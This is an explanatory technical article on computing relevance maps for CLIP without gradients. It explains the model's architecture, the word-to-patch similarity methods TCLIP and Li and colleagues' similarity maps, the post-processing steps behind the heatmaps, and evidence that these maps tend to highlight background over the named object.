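# Training-free relevance maps for CLIP: matching words to image patches without gradients

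## What does CLIP compute, and what is a relevance map?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model, released by OpenAI in 2021, that measures how well a text fits an image. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a single vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures the fit. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the model on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They then classified photographs without giving the model any labelled examples, by writing each category name into a caption and picking the caption with the highest cosine for each photograph. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million of those labelled photographs.

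CLIP computes a single number for an image and a text, which doesn't show which part of the image goes with the text. A relevance map shows this with a grid of values, one for each small square of the image, and is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers have devised many ways to compute these maps from a CLIP model without changing its weights. Some use only the ordinary run of the model from input to output, while others also compute derivatives. Interpreting a map requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

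### From patches to the image vector

Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models, five with convolutional networks as image encoders and three with vision transformers. Relevance maps fit the vision transformer most directly, because it keeps a separate vector for each square of the image from the first layer to the last. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer.

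The encoder first divides an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 49 patches at $P = 32$ and 196 at $P = 16$. CLIP model names include the patch size, as in ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, where B means "base" and L means "large". A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, with 768 coordinates in the base size and 1,024 in the large. The encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, because nothing else records where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token (CLS), at the start of the sequence. The class token is initially the same for every image. The symbol $x_i^{\ell}$ denotes the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $i = 0$ for the class token and $i = 1, \dots, N$ for the patches.

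The sequence then passes through $L$ layers, 12 in the base model and 24 in the large model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time.

Attention follows the recipe of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned linear maps produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well they match, and a softmax converts these matches into weights that are positive and sum to one:

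$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Position $i$ then receives $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, a weighted average of the values at all positions. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of coordinates in a query or key, keeps the dot products moderate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this scaling, the softmax can put nearly all its weight on a single position early in training, which impairs learning.

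A layer runs several such attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own linear maps: 12 heads in the base size, 16 in the large. A further linear map combines their outputs. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the combined result as a plain sum over heads and positions, by merging the value map and the output map of head $h$ into one matrix $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$. With that notation, and leaving out constant bias terms, a whole layer is

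$$\hat{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j=0}^{N} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{\ell-1})$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = \hat{x}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{x}_i^{\ell})\big)$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings the coordinates of one vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. MLP is the feed-forward block, which applies two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, using the same weights at every position. The leading term in each line is the residual addition, which means that each block adds its output to the existing vector. The class token's final vector therefore equals its starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks added.

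The attention sum is the only step that moves information between positions, so the final layer's attention block is the last place where information from a patch can reach the class token. The feed-forward block that follows still changes the patch vectors, but those changes cannot reach the class token.

After the last layer the encoder normalises the class token's vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix $P_I$, the projection into the shared space where images and texts can meet:

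$$u = P_I\, \mathrm{LN}(x_0^{L})$$

This $u$ is the image vector. The model also computes the $N$ final patch vectors $x_1^L, \dots, x_N^L$ but discards them.

### From words to the text vector

The text encoder is also a transformer. Its base size has 12 layers, 8 heads and vectors of 512 coordinates. It receives lower-cased text split into pieces, called word tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a map for a whole word may have to combine the maps of several tokens. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) averages them. The encoder puts a start token before the text and an end token (EOS) after it. Radford and colleagues give the maximum length as 76 tokens, but OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository sets it at 77.

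In the image encoder, each patch can draw on every other patch, but the text encoder's attention has a causal mask. Before the softmax, the encoder sets the match between a position and any later position to minus infinity, so the weight on the later position becomes zero. Each token therefore draws only on itself and the tokens before it. In the caption "a dog is playing with frisbee", the vector at "dog" depends only on the start token, "a" and "dog" at every layer, so it would be the same if the caption went on to describe a dog asleep on a sofa. The start token's vector is the same for all texts because nothing comes before it, and only the end token draws on the full sentence.

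Radford and colleagues kept the mask, which plays no part in matching images, so that one could start from a pretrained language model or add next-word prediction as a second training goal. They left both for future work.

Write $y_j^{\ell}$ for the vector at text position $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $M$ for the position of the end token. The text vector is

$$w = P_T\, \mathrm{LN}(y_M^{L_T})$$

where $L_T$ is the number of text layers and $P_T$ a second learned projection into the shared space.

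### The CLIP score and the loss behind it

The CLIP score of an image $I$ and a text $T$ is the cosine between their two vectors:

$$s(I, T) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

Small differences in cosine have a large effect because the released code multiplies the cosines by 100 before comparing captions. In the example on the front page of OpenAI's repository, CLIP compares a picture of its own design with the captions "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These probabilities imply that the cosine for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog".

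Training consisted of a matching game. Radford and colleagues took batches of $B = 32{,}768$ image–text pairs and computed the score $s_{bc}$ of every image $b$ with every text $c$ in the batch. For each image, a softmax over all the texts gives a probability to each of them, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the true caption. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each text over all the images, and the two losses are averaged:

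$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{bb}}}{\sum_{c} e^{\lambda s_{bc}}} + \log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{bb}}}{\sum_{c} e^{\lambda s_{cb}}}\right]$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. Training adjusts $\lambda$ along with the model's weights and caps it at 100. The loss is called "contrastive" because it falls when true pairs score high relative to mismatched ones.

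Every term in this loss is a CLIP score, which uses only two final vectors, the class token's and the end token's. The loss does not use the final vectors of the patches or the word tokens, so no term rewards the model for matching "dog" to the patches that show the dog. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) concludes that this is why patch features are weak at matching text locally. Patch vectors that go into an attention block still get a training signal. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) describes this signal as entering at the class token and reaching the patches in proportion to the class token's attention to them. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the patch vectors that come out of the last layer get no signal, because they play no part in the score. The projection $P_I$ has only had class-token vectors as input during training,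 so any sensible result it gives for a patch vector is a by-product.

### Two questions for one map

A relevance map can describe either a model's output or the relation between a word and a place in the image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, define it as a collection of scores for how important each pixel is to the model's prediction. Khan and Lee, who work on CLIP, compute a table with one row per word token and one column per patch, where each entry is a score for how strongly that word and patch go together. They describe it as decomposing the CLIP score, but they fill it with cosines between final patch vectors and final word vectors, which CLIP does not use to compute the score.

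So a map may answer either of two questions. One is where the named thing is, and a map does well on it if its high values coincide with the true outline of the object. This is localisation. The other is which parts of the image the CLIP score depends on, and a map that identifies those parts correctly has faithfulness. (Testers compare a map with hand-drawn outlines for localisation, and for faithfulness they typically delete parts of the image and watch the score.)

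When a model gets the right result from the wrong part of the picture, the regions it used differ from the object's location. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a Fisher vector model, on a public set of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector model is an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Both did well on the usual accuracy test. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* reports that, for "boat", the neural network relied on the boat's silhouette, whereas the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the water at the bottom of the picture for almost all the samples. A faithful map of the Fisher vector model has to highlight the water, so it will score badly on localisation. A map that outlined the boat would score well on localisation but hide the defect. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points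 out that the model will fail on a boat that sits on a trailer.

The water map might be wrong about the model. For a different category, horses, Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the maps by editing the images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag in a corner, and the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted it. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened the model's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's decision on horses.

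CLIP also relies on misleading background cues. Gandelsman and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows water birds and land birds against matching and mismatching backgrounds. Removing the attention heads associated with the background cue raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%, so the background had been affecting the score through those heads. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) evaluated eighteen CLIP variants and found that the problem persists across the model family. It also found that many errors earlier benchmarks had attributed to the background came instead from unusual viewpoints, changes of scale, or objects that closely resemble each other. Showing that the background caused a wrong answer therefore requires a faithful relevance map or an experiment on the image itself, even when the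 background is unusual.

People can't reliably tell by looking at a relevance map whether it shows what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Heatmaps are prone to this problem because a bright patch on the boat looks like good reasoning whether or not the model used it.

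### Forward pass, backward pass and "training-free"

A forward pass computes the layers in order, from pixels and word tokens to the score. A backward pass starts from an output number and applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse, which gives the derivative of that number with respect to any earlier quantity. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, which the software must keep in memory. OpenAI's sample code turns off this storage because scoring a caption requires only a forward pass.

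Training uses the forward and backward passes to differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights. A gradient map also uses both passes, but it differentiates the CLIP score with respect to pixels or intermediate vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. For instance, *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) applies one such procedure to five models, using each model's own weights, and gives every pixel a value for how much a small change there would alter the image–text similarity.

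Gradient maps are therefore "training-free" too. Khan and Lee call their method, TCLIP, both training-free and gradient-free, but only the second label distinguishes it from a gradient map. The difference is that only gradient maps need a backward pass. Forward maps are not necessarily faster, though. TCLIP takes 25 forward passes per map, because it averages over 25 shifted copies of the image, whereas Grad-CAM, a well-known gradient method, takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

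Some forward maps are more closely tied to CLIP's score than others, so pairing forward maps with localisation and gradient maps with faithfulness is too simple. Zhao and colleagues come close to this pairing when they object that forward maps may highlight features that the final prediction does not use. The objection is sound for maps built from final patch vectors, because those vectors never enter the score. It is weaker for a map built from the attention sum into the class token, because that sum, which the forward pass also computes, goes into the image vector.

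## How is a map read directly from word vectors and patch vectors?

The simplest forward map is a direct similarity map. It uses the final patch vectors, which CLIP computes and then discards. Each patch vector is passed through the projection that CLIP applies to the class token, and the map records the cosine between the result and a vector for the text. Turning these cosines into a coloured picture takes several more steps, some of which can change what a viewer concludes.

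### One vector for the whole text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, proposed a map of this kind under the name "image-text similarity map". They take the formula for the CLIP score and put each patch in the class token's place. If $p_i$ is the final patch vector $x_i^L$ after projection into the shared space, and $w$ is the text vector, the value for patch $i$ is

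$$m_i = \frac{p_i \cdot w}{\|p_i\|\,\|w\|}$$

Each patch has one of these values, so ViT-B/32 gives a 7 by 7 grid of 49 values. Li and colleagues describe the map as showing CLIP's "raw predictions", though this is a loose description because CLIP predicts nothing from its patches. They thought the map was worth drawing because CLIP already computes the patch vectors and earlier explanation methods had ignored them.

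The software only has to run an image through the encoder once, and can then compare the patch vectors with any number of texts, whereas a gradient map needs a new backward pass for each text. The method also works without a vision transformer. Li and colleagues drew the same map for two of CLIP's convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose last layer also yields a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. They found that the map tends to score the background above the named object on both transformers and convolutional networks. This reversal has prompted most of the later work on forward maps.

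### One vector for each word

A map made from the text vector covers the whole text, so "a dog is playing with frisbee" gives one grid that cannot separate the dog from the frisbee. Khan and Lee argue that such maps tend to highlight only the most dominant object. Their method, TCLIP, replaces the single text vector with one vector per word token.

TCLIP runs both encoders and keeps the vectors at all positions after the final layer. (Khan and Lee call these "intermediate hidden states", although they come from the last layer.) It multiplies the image vectors by the projection $P_I$ and the text vectors by the projection $P_T$. It then drops the positions that stand for no particular patch or word: the class token on the image side, and the start token, the end token and any padding on the text side. Finally it divides every remaining vector by its own length and multiplies the two sets together.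 With $t_j$ for the projected vector of word token $j$, the result is a table with entries

$$S_{ji} = \frac{t_j \cdot p_i}{\|t_j\|\,\|p_i\|}$$

Each row is the map for one word token. If each of the six words in the frisbee caption is a single token, ViT-B/32 gives a table of 6 rows and 49 columns, or 294 cosines.

TCLIP removes the end token's row and the class token's column from its table. If it kept both, the entry where they meet would be the CLIP score, provided that the calculation includes CLIP's final layer normalisation. The rest of the end token's row would be the image-text similarity map of 2022.

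Xiao (2025), in *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, describes the same word-by-patch map for jina-clip-v2, a CLIP-style model from the search company Jina AI. An engineer there built it as an experiment, after altering the model's software to expose the vectors of single words and patches. In Xiao's examples, words such as "moon" and "branches" line up well with the right parts of the picture. Xiao nonetheless calls the map a heuristic, because the model was never trained to match single words to patches. He offers two reasons why a rough match might arise anyway. A word and a certain look may occur together so often in the training pairs that their vectors become more similar, and attention among patches may give a distinctive thing, such as a dog's face, a consistent vector. Neither reason guarantees a match for any given word. Xiao judges the maps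 noisy and inconsistent, though he reports no measurements.

The two methods treat a word made of several tokens differently. Jina's code averages the token vectors and computes one map from the average, while Khan and Lee compute a map for each token and average the maps. The difference is smaller than it looks. Averaging the cosines gives the same pattern as averaging the token vectors after setting each to length one, so the two differ only when the code averages vectors of unequal length, in which case the longer ones count for more. (If TCLIP applies its threshold before it averages, the results can differ further.)

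### A worked example with three patches

Suppose that the shared space has two dimensions instead of several hundred. The word "dog" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The image has three patches, with vectors A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (−4, 3), all of length 5. The cosine for A is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4}{1 \times 5} = \frac{5}{5} = 1.00$$

The same calculation gives 4.8/5 = 0.96 for B and 0/5 = 0 for C, so the map for "dog" is bright at A, almost as bright at B, and dark at C. Adding the words "grass" and "ship" gives a small table.

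| Word | A (3, 4) | B (4, 3) | C (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| "grass" (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "ship" (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

Dividing by the length of each patch vector discards that length and keeps only the direction. If A shrank from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), its dot product with "dog" would fall from 5 to 0.5, far below B's 4.8, but its cosine would still be 1.00. A patch with a short vector can therefore be as bright on the map as a patch with a long one, if both vectors point the same way.

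The formula also leaves out the class token's attention weights. In the last layer, the class token might put nine tenths of its attention on C and almost none on A. The image vector would then take far more from C, but the map for "dog" would still be brightest at A. Attention does affect the map indirectly, because it moves information between patches as their final vectors are computed. Khan and Lee acknowledge a similar gap on the text side, where TCLIP treats all word tokens as contributing equally. They propose weighting the tokens by the text encoder's attention in future work.

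Reading down the table's columns gives the best word for each patch. Patches A and B match "dog" best, and C matches "grass" best. But in the row for "grass", the brightest patch is A, which its column labels "dog". *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a forum post, describes a column reading for a vision transformer. Patches showing a cat were labeled "cat" and patches showing a toilet were labeled "toilet", so the labels worked much like a segmentation of the image. That success doesn't carry over to the map for one word, because a patch that has high cosines with every word is bright in every row. Columns avoid this problem because they compare words within a single patch. However, a column reading needs a list of candidate words and always assigns one of them, even if nothing on the list is in the picture.

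The example also makes it possible to check whether a table of cosines can add up to a score for the whole image. Xiao's analysis assumes that each encoder forms its single vector by averaging. In that case the dot product of the two averages does equal the average of all the word–patch dot products:

$$u \cdot w = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_i \cdot t_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of word tokens. For "dog" alone, the three dot products of 5, 4.8 and 0 average 3.27, which equals the dot product of "dog" with the average patch, (1, 3.33). This equality does not hold for cosines, since the cosine of "dog" with the average patch is 0.94 and the average of the three cosines is 0.65. OpenAI's vision transformers also do not satisfy the assumption, because they take the image vector from the class token instead of averaging the patches.

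### From a grid of cosines to a picture

The first step after computing the cosines is to arrange the 49 values, unchanged, in a 7 by 7 grid that matches the positions of the patches. Attention has mixed information from the whole image into each patch's final vector, so a value can also reflect what lies outside its square, although the grid makes it look as if it describes only that square.

Next, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each value from ViT-B/32 covers 1,024 pixels. Interpolation fills the space between patch centres with intermediate values, so a point halfway between A and C in the example would get 0.5 for "dog", a value that CLIP did not compute for any part of the image. The smooth slopes in an enlarged heatmap don't show where the dog ends within a patch.

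In the maps of 2022, Li and colleagues then rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$m_i' = \frac{m_i - \min_k m_k}{\max_k m_k - \min_k m_k}$$

This min-max scaling makes faint differences visible, but it discards how high the scores were. Cosines of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do cosines of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The scaling also produces a bright spot when the object is not in the image. In the example, "ship" has no positive cosine with any patch, but scaling turns its row into 0, 0.04 and 1, so patch C is as bright for "ship" as patch A is for "dog".

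Real maps show the effect too. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed a map for an empty text, made up of only the start and end tokens. Its bright spots were much like the stray ones in the maps for real category names. They took this as evidence that the spots come from features that many texts share. A bright spot in a single map is therefore weak evidence that the object is present. The map can be compared with a second one for an empty or unrelated text, drawn on the same colour scale.

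To deal with the coarse grid, TCLIP makes 25 copies of the image, shifted by several distances in eight directions, and computes a map for each. Khan and Lee don't list the distances, but 25 fits one unshifted copy plus three distances in each direction. Each shift changes where the patch borders cross the dog. A 16-pixel shift, for example, puts the borders where the middles of the patches had been. TCLIP then realigns the maps and combines them pixel by pixel with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. If five copies gave a pixel 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the plain mean would be 0.42, while the mean without the lowest and highest values would be 0.33.

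The trimming removes bright spots that appear in only one or two copies. Some of those are noise, but a small object may fill most of a patch only when the patch borders fall around it, and the trimmed mean would then remove a correct high value. Shifting also leaves an empty strip along one or two edges of each copy. The software must fill this strip, so values near the border of the picture depend partly on filler pixels. Khan and Lee do not specify what filler they use.

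The next step decides which patches count as foreground. TCLIP treats the scores for a word as a mixture of two groups, a low one for the background and a high one for the object, each with a bell-shaped distribution. This is a two-component Gaussian mixture model. The software estimates the centre and spread of each group and the share of patches in it, then sets a threshold $\tau$ at the score where the two curves cross. Scores at or above $\tau$ stay as they are, and the rest drop to the lowest score in the map:

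$$M_{ji} = \begin{cases} S_{ji} & \text{if } S_{ji} \ge \tau \\ \min_k S_{jk} & \text{if } S_{ji} < \tau \end{cases}$$

If five patches have scores of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.22 and the threshold is 0.15, this step changes the scores to 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.22. The third and fourth patches were 0.02 apart and are now 0.08 apart, so a slight difference has become a visible edge. Khan and Lee point out that they set the background to the minimum score, not to zero. This matters because cosines can be negative. If all the scores for a word were below zero, a background set to zero would be the brightest part of the picture.

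A two-group mixture model always fits two groups, so it can split a single cluster of nearly equal scores just as it splits a dog from a lawn. With ViT-B/32, it estimates five quantities from as few as 49 scores. Khan and Lee report that "with", in "a woman with her dog and cat", gets a focused map that bridges the woman and her pets, and that "minimalist" highlights empty space. They interpret the second map as a sign that CLIP associates minimalism with visual sparsity. They may be right, but the threshold tends to give any word a compact bright region, so the map's focus is not evidence for that association. The region's location could be evidence if it fell on empty space in many pictures and the regions for unrelated words fell elsewhere.

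The last step smooths the map with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. This softens the blocky edges left by the patches and the threshold. It also spreads brightness across the object's real outline and makes the abrupt cut at $\tau$ look like a gradual fall in relevance.

### Choices that change the map

Two people who both compute "the similarity between a word and the patches" can get different maps, because the recipe leaves several decisions open.

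One choice is which text vector to compare with the patch vectors. In 2022 Li and colleagues used the vector for the prompt "a photo of the" followed by the category name. In 2023 Li and colleagues put each name into 85 caption templates and averaged the text vectors. An average depends less on the wording of any one caption and suits a list of categories, but it cannot show how CLIP handles a particular sentence. A word token's vector comes from a particular sentence and can distinguish objects named in it, such as a dog and a frisbee. However, CLIP's training compared only the vector for the whole caption with images, and a word token's vector also carries information from the words before it.

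The patch vectors can come from the final layer or the one before it, and neither choice fully matches how CLIP was trained. CLIP's projection was trained on vectors from the final layer, which is a reason to take the patch vectors from there, as both Li's group and Khan and Lee do. But the final layer's patch vectors received no training signal. Those from one layer earlier did, but the projection was never trained on vectors taken directly from that layer.

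CLIP applies a final layer normalisation to the class token just before the projection, but TCLIP's equations leave it out. In this normalisation, dividing by the spread mostly changes a vector's length, which doesn't affect a cosine, but subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift change its direction. In the example, if the learned scale only halved the first coordinate and the projection changed nothing, patch A would become (1.5, 4) and B would become (2, 3). Their cosines with "dog" would be 0.96 and 1.00, so B would now be the brightest patch.

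Common software makes it easy to miss the layer normalisation before the projection. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, has a version of CLIP whose image encoder returns 50 final vectors of 768 coordinates for a 7 by 7 grid, one for the class token and 49 for the patches. According to *Last hidden state vs pooler output in CLIPVisionModel*, a thread on the company's forum, the encoder produces a separate output for the whole image by applying the layer normalisation to the class token's vector. Someone who projects the 49 patch vectors as returned therefore skips the normalisation. In the copy of the text encoder included in Rofunc, a robotics library, the code normalises every text position before picking out the end token. A programmer who takes both sets of vectors just before the projection can therefore end up with normalised words and unnormalised patches.

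Only TCLIP's code could show which version Khan and Lee ran, and they do not appear to have published it. Neither their paper nor their poster links to any code, and Khan's personal site, *Wajahat's homepage*, lists none. The paper is also short on detail because the workshop that accepted it, XAI4CV (2026), asked for at most four pages in its non-proceedings track. Anyone who rebuilds TCLIP has to try the map both with and without the normalisation.

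Resolution depends first on the patch size, with grids that range from 7 by 7 for ViT-B/32 to 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14. In 2022 Li and colleagues observed that finer grids show more detail but also more obvious noise, and they attributed the weaker results of ViT-B/16 in a version of the map with retrained projections to this noise. Enlarging the input image also produces more patches. For one task in 2023 they enlarged the images to 512 by 512, which gives ViT-B/16 1,024 patches instead of 196, but this requires stretching the position vectors over a grid that was not used in training. For their tests of the maps in both papers, they resized the whole photograph to a square instead of cropping it, so the maps reach the edges of the scene but everything in it is distorted.

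The last decision is which threshold to apply to the map when a task needs an outline, a box or a set of points. For each test image in 2022, Li and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that best matched the true outline. This prevents a bad threshold from lowering a good map's score, but it works only for images whose outlines are already known. In 2023 they used a fixed threshold of 0.8 on the scaled map to choose points for the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines whatever lies under the points it receives. Because min-max scaling sets the highest value to 1, at least one point always passes, even when the object is absent.

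Khan and Lee use the Gaussian mixture threshold only for the heatmaps that people look at. For the boxes in their object-detection test, they use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that makes the values on each side as similar as possible. They then draw a box around the largest connected bright region, so if a photograph shows two dogs apart from each other, the box can hold only one of them. TCLIP's box score therefore tests the averaged cosines and Otsu's threshold, but not the mixture threshold used for its published heatmaps.

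## Why does direct similarity often favour the background?

CLIP's direct similarity map for "dog" is usually brighter on the lawn around the dog than on the dog itself, the reverse of what it should be. Li and colleagues noticed this reversal in 2022, and other groups have since found it with different measures, models and photographs. They agree much less about the cause. TCLIP seems to contradict them all, because it compares words with the same final patch vectors and still finds the named object.

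### How strong is the reversal?

Li and colleagues measure the reversal with mean score contrast. Let $m'_k$ be the value at pixel $k$ of a map scaled to run from 0 to 1, $G$ the set of pixels inside the object's hand-drawn outline, and $B$ the set of all other pixels. The contrast for one image is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} m'_k \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B} m'_k$$

The mean score contrast is an average over the images in each category and then over the categories. It can range from −100% to 100%, and a negative value means that the background is brighter than the object. Li and colleagues computed it in 2023 for five CLIP models on four datasets, and all twenty values were negative.

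| Model | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50% | −27.88% | −14.02% | −19.17% |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30% | −23.48% | −9.90% | −17.31% |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86% | −24.06% | −17.68% | −21.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84% | −19.86% | −16.73% | −23.37% |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34% | −24.42% | −20.26% | −27.51% |

A bigger model does not help much. ViT-L/14, the largest of the five, had the strongest reversal on COCO. A backward pass does not prevent the reversal either, since Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 also had negative contrast on all four datasets.

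If a map scores the background higher than the object, reversing its values should improve it. Li and colleagues tried this in 2022 under the name RCLIP ("Reversed CLIP"), which replaces every value $m'_k$ with $1 - m'_k$. They scored the result by intersection over union, the area shared by the thresholded map and the true outline divided by the total area they cover. In the 2023 comparison, reversal raised this score from 27.87% to 48.00% for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S50.

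The starting figure of 27.87% probably reflects no localisation at all. A map that marks the whole image as "object" gets an overlap equal to the object's share of the image. All five models scored between 27.87% and 28.18% on this dataset, as expected if the best threshold marked nearly the whole image as object.

The RCLIP results also show how the measure was computed. The formula that Li and colleagues printed in 2023 could mean dividing both sums by the area of the whole picture, which would tend to give a small object a negative value even on a good map. But then inverting a map would not simply flip the sign. For ResNet-50 the sign simply flips on all four datasets (26.50% against −26.50%, for instance), so they must have averaged the two regions separately. For ViT-B/16 the 2023 figures are not exact opposites (16.14% against −18.84%), probably because the two rows come from different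 runs. The 2022 figures for the same model are exact opposites, and there the overlap rose from 27.94% to 47.38%.

*CLIP Tricks You* ranks individual patches in photographs from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each text describes one particular object in the scene. ViT-L/14 divided each photograph into 576 patches, and a patch counted as part of the object if the object's outline covered more than half of it. When ranked by similarity to the text vector, the object's patches clustered near the bottom. They also ranked low by similarity to the image vector, though not quite as low. The object's patches ranked low in the same test on MetaCLIP, which follows CLIP's recipe with more and cleaner data, and on SigLIP, which replaces the softmax in the loss with a sigmoid.

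That ranking was meant to save computation in models that feed CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, which can run faster if most of the patches are discarded first. *CLIP Tricks You* compares three ways of choosing which patches to keep, with between 29 and 288 left, and scores how well the system then outlines the described object. Keeping the patches most similar to the text gave an average score of 52.7, much worse than the 65.0 from keeping random patches. Keeping the least similar patches gave 66.1, only slightly better than random. The paper's explanation is that patches from the object alone lack the surroundings needed to draw its edge.

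*AnchorPrune* (2026) reports a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. With 64 patches kept, choosing them by negated similarity instead of raw similarity raised the score from 80.2 to 85.8 on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell which objects are present. With 32 patches, the score rose from 74.2 to 85.3. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in the image, the choice made almost no difference (56.0 against 56.1 with 64 patches). The paper does not claim that CLIP's similarity is always inverted.

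*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this reversal on COCO, using boxes around the objects. The average response to the category name was lower inside the box than outside it, by 0.042 for ViT-B/16 and 0.048 for ViT-L/14. The patch with the highest response fell inside the box in only 19.9% of cases for ViT-B/16 and 14.0% for ViT-L/14.

### Bright spots that appear for any text

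The stray bright spots that appear even for an empty string are a separate fault from reversal, though the two are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues attribute the spots to "redundant features", which many categories share.

They backed this up with a count over the PASCAL Context dataset, where maps for real category names were closer to the empty-string map than to a map of zeros. That is weak support, since two maps built from the same patch vectors will usually resemble each other more than either resembles zero. The more convincing evidence is that subtracting the shared features, after they had corrected the reversal by other means, raised mean score contrast from 31.15% to 34.32%. The earlier correction had added 47.88 points, so the spots are at most a minor part of the contrast problem. Because they made the subtraction only after that correction, the result doesn't show how it would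 affect an ordinary CLIP map.

An empty string behaves so much like a real caption partly because of how attention is distributed in the text encoder. *CLIP Tricks You* reports that, in the last text layer, the end token gives 0.68 of its attention to the start token and only 0.14 to the words that describe the object. Since the start token's vector never changes, much of what the end token takes in is the same for "dog", "ship" and an empty string. However, a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the value vector it multiplies may be short. The paper argues that this attention pattern also contributes to the reversal. The pattern could explain why maps for different texts look alike, but not why the shared part should match the background better than the object.

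On the image side, several papers trace disturbances in patch vectors to a few unusual patches or coordinates. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes "global patches", which receive high attention from every other patch. Because attention weights must sum to one, this leaves less weight for links between similar patches. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports patches that draw attention away from the target because certain coordinates of their vectors are too active. Filtering out those patches improved segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a category.

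Removing patches with abnormally long vectors doesn't necessarily remove the preference for the background. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* by comparing versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, with and without registers. Registers get rid of these patches by giving the model extra positions for storing global information. The patch most similar to the image vector lay inside the object's box in 39.8% of photographs without registers and in 37.6% with them.

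### Pooling as the cause

CLIP's transformers pool many patch vectors into one image vector through the class token's weighted average. In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed that this kind of averaging causes a "semantic shift", in which object features end up at background patches and vice versa.

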